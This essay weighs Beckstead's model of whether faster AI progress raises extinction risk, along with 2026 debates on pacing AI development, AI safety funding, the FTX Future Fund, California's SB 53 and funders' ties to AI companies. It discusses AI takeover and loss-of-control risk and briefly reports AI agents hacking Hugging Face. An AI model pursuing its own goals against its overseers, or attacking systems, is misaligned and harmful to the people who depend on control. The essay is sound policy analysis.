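The model doesn't specify how much a year of preparation reduces risk, which is the hardest part. In Beckstead's example, 20 more years of research would cut the risk from AI in half, from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of research then removes an average of 0.125 percentage points, or 2.5% of the original risk. Losing one of those years adds less risk than the 0.16 points we avoid by being exposed to other dangers for one year less, so faster progress is safer in this example. This table shows how the result changes with the ratio.

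| AI risk ÷ other risk | AI's share of all risk | Rise in AI risk that cancels out one year gained | Safer choice if a year of research removes 2.5% of AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 11.8% | Faster |
| 0.36 | 26% | 3.3% | Faster |
| 0.47 | 32% | 2.5% | No difference |
| 1 | 50% | 1.2% | Slower |
| 10 | 91% | 0.12% | Slower |

The conclusion reverses once AI makes up about a third of all the risk, not far above the 26% in the survey. Brian Tomasik, a researcher who commented on the post, put his ratio close to 10. At that ratio, slowing down would be safer even if an extra year of preparation removed only 1/850 of the risk from AI.

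Beckstead said he had little confidence in the survey, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to take it "with a grain of salt". The participants had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, so they were probably more worried than most people. They put the risk from weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, at 5%, and the risk from an accident with it at 0.5%. This hypothetical technology accounts for more of the 14 points than nuclear war and engineered pandemics combined. Without it, the other risks total roughly 8.5 points, or 0.1 a year, and Beckstead's own example favours going slower.

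The model also has the weakness of spreading risk evenly over time, when a future technology poses no danger until someone invents it. If advanced AI is due in 2050 and nanotechnology in 2060, AI will already be available to deal with the dangers of nanotechnology, so getting AI sooner doesn't reduce them. Safe AI might not remove every other risk, since countries could still use their nuclear weapons. The model also ignores who builds AI first, which could matter more than the date. Beckstead concluded that the net effect of faster AI was unclear, which challenged the assumption that speeding up AI made extinction more likely.

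### The same argument in 2026

AI researchers' estimates of the danger have not moved very far from the conference's 5%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5% or 10% in a 2023 survey of researchers, depending on the wording of the question about extinction and similar outcomes. But some people now expect the danger sooner. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* covered a September 2026 warning by the head of alignment science at Anthropic, a leading AI company, whose estimate was for the next decade.

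Paul Christiano, who had commented on a draft of Beckstead's 2015 post, said in an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the chance of AI taking over within the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. A takeover need not kill everyone, so his takeover estimate isn't directly comparable with the other estimates. But if he is even roughly right about timing, Beckstead's main guess in 2017, that AI would take longer than a couple of decades, was too slow. Beckstead had still treated an earlier arrival as a possibility worth preparing for.

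Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such percentages sound scientific but have no data behind them. The same is true of the figures Beckstead used. His model can't make them more reliable, but it does show how much the answer depends on them.

If the risk from AI is now 10% and the other dangers still add 0.16 percentage points a year, a year's delay makes us safer when it removes more than 1.6% of the risk from AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two spent on alignment (making AI pursue what its designers intend) could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. If two years removed only a fifth of the risk, each year would remove about 10% of it, roughly six times the threshold. In that case, the other dangers would have to be about six times as great as the 2008 survey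 implied for speed to be safer.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the AI models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Beckstead had already acknowledged in 2015, as a limitation of the model, that preparation might achieve more once AI was further along. So someone could consistently have favoured faster progress in 2017 and favour slowing down now.

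Bostrom similarly concludes that it is best to move quickly and then pause briefly before releasing the most powerful systems, but he is far more willing to take risks. He considers only people already alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and he supposes that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400. Launching it immediately, rather than never, would then increase their life expectancy unless the chance of it killing everyone was above 97%. When he allows for safety improving over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most.

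Bostrom is less patient than Beckstead because he counts ordinary deaths among the harms of waiting. About 2.5% of the people in his model die each year, some 15 times Beckstead's yearly figure for extinction. Beckstead's concern for future generations favours patience, because civilisation can survive ordinary deaths but not extinction. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's position accelerationism and finds it abhorrent in the present circumstances.

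Support for slowing down now extends well beyond the effective altruism movement. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. They pointed out that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, a problem that Beckstead's model leaves out. After Amodei's essay, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly backed the call, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back, according to Goertzel (2026) in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly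 Abortive "AI Slowdown"*.

Amodei and Häggström disagree about how much to slow AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He proposes a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help improve its successors, and Anthropic will voluntarily try 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

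Eli Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years and therefore require an agreement with China. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait after every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. By Beckstead's figures, a four-week delay adds only about 0.013 percentage points of other extinction risk. That delay would be worthwhile even if it did very little good, but it may be too short to do even that much.

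## Why was money for AI safety hard to spend in 2017, and is it still?

Extra time before powerful AI arrives helps only if somebody uses it to prepare. In 2017 Open Philanthropy had money to fund that preparation but too few people to give it to. When Wiblin asked where people were hardest to find, Beckstead first named AI strategy, his term for the political question of how companies and states should handle very powerful AI.

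### Two dangers that feed each other

Beckstead described two ways AI could go badly wrong. The first is that alignment fails and people lose control of a very powerful system that pursues a goal of its own. The second can happen even if the system does exactly what its users want, because what they want may be bad for everyone else. A group with a large lead in AI could gain enormous power over people who don't have the technology.

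Fear of the second danger makes the first worse. Suppose two countries are close to building such a system and neither knows how to align it. Both would be safer if they waited. But each worries about what the other would do with the power, so each has a reason to keep building a system it may not be able to control. Dewey (2017) added in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* that a developer who spends time and money on safety has less of both for the race.

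A technical solution to alignment would therefore leave part of the problem unsolved. Beckstead also wanted a plan for what to do once very powerful systems exist. The plan would have to deal with both dangers and be acceptable to the main companies and governments. He thought technical work still got far too little attention, but effective altruists had at least discussed it a lot, while far fewer had thought about such a plan.

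Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI programme, said technical work was easier to fund because computer science departments already had people with the right skills. A funder could pay professors to take on students, and pay for workshops where they would meet others working on the same problems. One problem was how an AI system can learn what people want when that is harder to measure than a bank balance, and another was how to make sure a system trained in a few situations behaves well in new ones.

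AI strategy needed people who understood geopolitics, the history of technology and machine learning, and no academic field trained them in all three. Dewey admitted that "we're not really sure how to build this field". Open Philanthropy was trying small grants to see who was productive.

### The grants up to October 2017

Open Philanthropy's main AI grants by the time of the interview were:

| Recipient | Date | Amount |
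|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, for a research competition | 2015 | $1.2 million |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | August 2016 | $5.6 million over five years |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 2016 | $0.5 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | March 2017 | $2.0 million |
| OpenAI | March 2017 | $30 million over three years |
| Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | July 2017 | $2.4 million over four years |
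| Berkeley AI Research and Percy Liang's laboratory at Stanford | 2017 | about $2.8 million together |
| MIRI, renewal | October 2017 | $3.75 million over three years |

The first grant helped pay for proposals on making AI robust and beneficial, according to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). Bostrom's institute received the smaller of the two March 2017 grants. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists that grant under the funder's AI programme.

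Several of the others followed Dewey's approach of paying established academics. Stuart Russell, who leads the Berkeley centre, co-wrote one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and Open Philanthropy knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who focused more on the risks. It still gave only a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one of Open Philanthropy's advisers. Two-thirds of the Montreal grant went to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, whose group Open Philanthropy (2017) considered one of the world's leading deep learning laboratories.

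MIRI was a harder case because Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about its research and struggled to judge the technical quality. An outstanding machine learning researcher then wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, which concerns how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. The review mattered a lot because so few people were qualified to write one. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains that Open Philanthropy was still sceptical after considering all its advisers' views, but decided to cover about half of MIRI's budget because the work now seemed to have a real chance of being extremely valuable.

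Beckstead and Wiblin didn't mention the OpenAI grant, although it made up three-quarters of the roughly $40 million that Karnofsky reported for AI in 2017. OpenAI, then a non-profit, had asked about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed a partnership in which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to matter more than the money. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that only studied the risks.

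That prediction about OpenAI has held up well. The value of the board seat is harder to judge. A commenter on *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* wrote that Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it is difficult to show what a single director changed. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. Helen Toner, his former colleague at Open Philanthropy, joined that year and was one of the four directors who dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and Toner lost her seat. The board had less power in practice than it had formally, which is a serious problem for a grant made mainly to gain influence.

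### Too few people to pay

Beckstead compared effective altruism with Teach for America, which trains large numbers of graduates for the same job, teaching in schools. Effective altruism had no standard role like that for its most important work. The closest thing was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, and he wanted people to emphasise it less. He thought the movement needed to find the right roles for the people it had, including managers and people who could run an organisation well. He didn't think it needed 2,000 people working on AI strategy.

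Reading biographies had convinced him that people rarely achieve something great in their spare time. He asked listeners to find a piece of a problem to work on full-time and become expert in. Someone who was very good at deep learning could do a PhD or apply for the residency at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, which was a faster way into the industry. He recommended no particular degree for AI strategy, which required good judgement and an interest in how institutions work. People could start by trying to answer some of the open questions 80,000 Hours had listed.

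He also wanted more people in the American government, but didn't know which parts mattered most. He pointed to Jason Matheny as a model. Matheny then ran the intelligence agencies' research funding body and later led the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation. For work on pandemics, he suggested a doctorate in immunology or vaccine development, or a fellowship in biosecurity policy.

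This advice was sensible for a small field, though it depended heavily on a few employers and on personal contacts. Beckstead also recommended Google Brain without discussing an important objection, which is that a person who joins an AI company to make its systems safer may also help it build more powerful ones sooner.

When Beckstead read lists of humanity's great achievements in science, politics and commerce, he found that philanthropists had played a fairly limited part. More of the successes came from people "out in the trenches" with a new idea or a new organisation. He said this might be his biggest uncertainty about whether he was doing the best thing with his career. Such lists probably understate the role of funders, since the inventor usually gets the credit, but they suggest that money achieves little until someone capable wants to use it.

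### From $40 million to $1 billion

AI safety funding has grown sharply since 2017. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical AI safety, security and field-building. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, roughly 25 times the 2017 figure for AI. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

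Coefficient Giving can spend so much partly because some organisations can now use large grants. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, and its staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Grantees can also spend more per person because Coefficient Giving encourages them to buy more computing power and offer salaries that compete with those of AI companies.

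The funder has also sped up its own decisions. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after first talking with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Even so, Coefficient Giving says a shortage of staff time is the main thing preventing it from achieving more. It also sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It now tries to create some of the missing organisations itself by looking for founders, particularly among employees of leading AI companies.

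The number of people in the field has grown more slowly than the money. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. A commenter thought this was probably a serious undercount because it left out dozens of organisations. The number of technical researchers doubled to 600, while the number of people in governance, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. Non-technical work, which Beckstead found harder to staff, has therefore grown faster, but companies and governments still haven't agreed on the kind of plan he wanted.

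Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments come to about $320,000 for each of the 1,100 people in the field. At $1 billion, the figure would be about $900,000 unless the field also grew quickly in 2026. The comparison is rough, because other funders employ some of these people and a lot of the money pays for computers. Still, Beckstead's diagnosis looks right, since capable people are still scarce even though money has become much easier to spend.

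More money is probably coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, it would come to about $40 billion a year across all causes. Coefficient Giving argues that this is a reason to spend quickly now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before the money arrives.

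### The Future Fund

Beckstead had already tried spending quickly. He left Open Philanthropy in 2021 to run the foundation of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. In February 2022 the foundation launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion.

The fund had only a handful of staff. To avoid becoming a bottleneck, they held an open call for applications and gave many outsiders budgets for recommending grants. By the end of June they had committed about $132 million, a pace that Open Philanthropy had taken years to reach.

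FTX collapsed in November, when customers tried to withdraw their deposits and it couldn't pay them. Beckstead and his team resigned the day before it filed for bankruptcy. They said the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments, and that they had fundamental questions about the integrity of the business behind it. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Charities lost promised grants they had counted on, and Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of grants already paid.

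The fund's small team committed money very fast by letting other people make many of the decisions. The fund ended too soon to tell whether those decisions were good. Fraud at the exchange caused the collapse. Slower grantmaking would not have prevented it, but would have left fewer charities exposed. Putting the money in a separate foundation before promising it to anyone would have been safer, but might not have protected grants made with stolen deposits.

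Depending on a single donor made the damage much worse. In explaining its OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it often hesitated to provide too large a share of an organisation's funding, and admitted that it was less comfortable with its share at other AI grantees. The problem remains. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) acknowledges that AI safety has other funders, such as Longview Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Coefficient Giving is far larger. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving has itself conceded that its share of the funding is concentrated, and has asked other donors to correct its blind spots.

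Anthropic has real products and revenue, so a repeat of FTX is unlikely if its employees become donors. But their donations would tie many charities' budgets to the price of AI shares. A crash could hit several donors at once, so having more donors would offer less protection than it seems.

### From grants to laws

Beckstead then co-founded the Secure AI Project, which develops and promotes AI safety laws, a move consistent with the doubt about funders he had expressed to Wiblin. Its best-known success is California's SB 53, which it co-sponsored with the advocacy groups Encode and Economic Security Action California. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025.

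The law requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns about such risks. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill by Wiener. That bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and let the state sue those that failed.

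SB 53 is a good example of what a small policy group can help achieve. It applies to companies with vastly more money than its sponsors, and it will stay in force even if the sponsors lose their funding. But many people deserve credit for it, and nobody can say how much difference the Secure AI Project made. The law is also modest. It mostly requires companies to disclose and follow their own plans, which makes dangerous behaviour easier to spot but falls some way short of preventing it. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is tiny for a company like OpenAI.

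### Too close to the companies?

Critics in 2026 argue that the people funding AI safety are too close to the people building AI. Some of these ties were already visible in 2017. In its account of the OpenAI grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and Karnofsky, who is now married to Daniela, works there.

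The sums have become much larger. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, when investors valued the company at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the pledges were worth $37.8 billion. Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, warns that an IPO would send billions to a movement that has already done great harm, and cites Bankman-Fried as an example. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants people outside the movement to take the lead.

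Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) objects that much of the money circulates within a small community of researchers and activists, and that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth around $1.5 trillion. The second objection is weak, because a company can be worth that much and still spend too little on safety. Jacobin's argument that safety research often makes AI more capable is more persuasive. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind worked together on training AI with human ratings of its behaviour, which Dewey praised as a promising approach to alignment. The same technique later helped turn language models into popular products.

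The most worrying conflict concerns the organisations that check companies' safety claims. Karnofsky, who led a revision of Anthropic's safety policy, has acknowledged that its employees could become major donors to the non-profits that might review the company. A reviewer who hopes for a donation has a reason to be gentle, even if nobody orders it. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, goes further and accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. Transformer, which reported the accusation, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. A refusal alone doesn't prove Elmore right about the motive, because a funder might think the campaign won't work.

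The best reply comes from Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive. He told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He argued that philanthropists should pay for independent experts in the meantime, because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse what had happened. Berger said that this kind of expertise clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. To protect its independence, METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, doesn't accept money from AI companies or their executives.

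Berger is right that outside experts need someone to pay them, and money from Facebook shares compromises them less than money from the company under review. But Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Smith expects Coefficient Giving to be one of the main ways the new AI fortunes are given away. Coefficient Giving's independence will be harder to defend as it relies more on that money.

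SB 53 doesn't settle the argument. It places legal duties on Anthropic, but Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. A better test would be whether Coefficient Giving is willing to fund a serious campaign that Anthropic opposes, such as one for the general pause that Amodei rejects.
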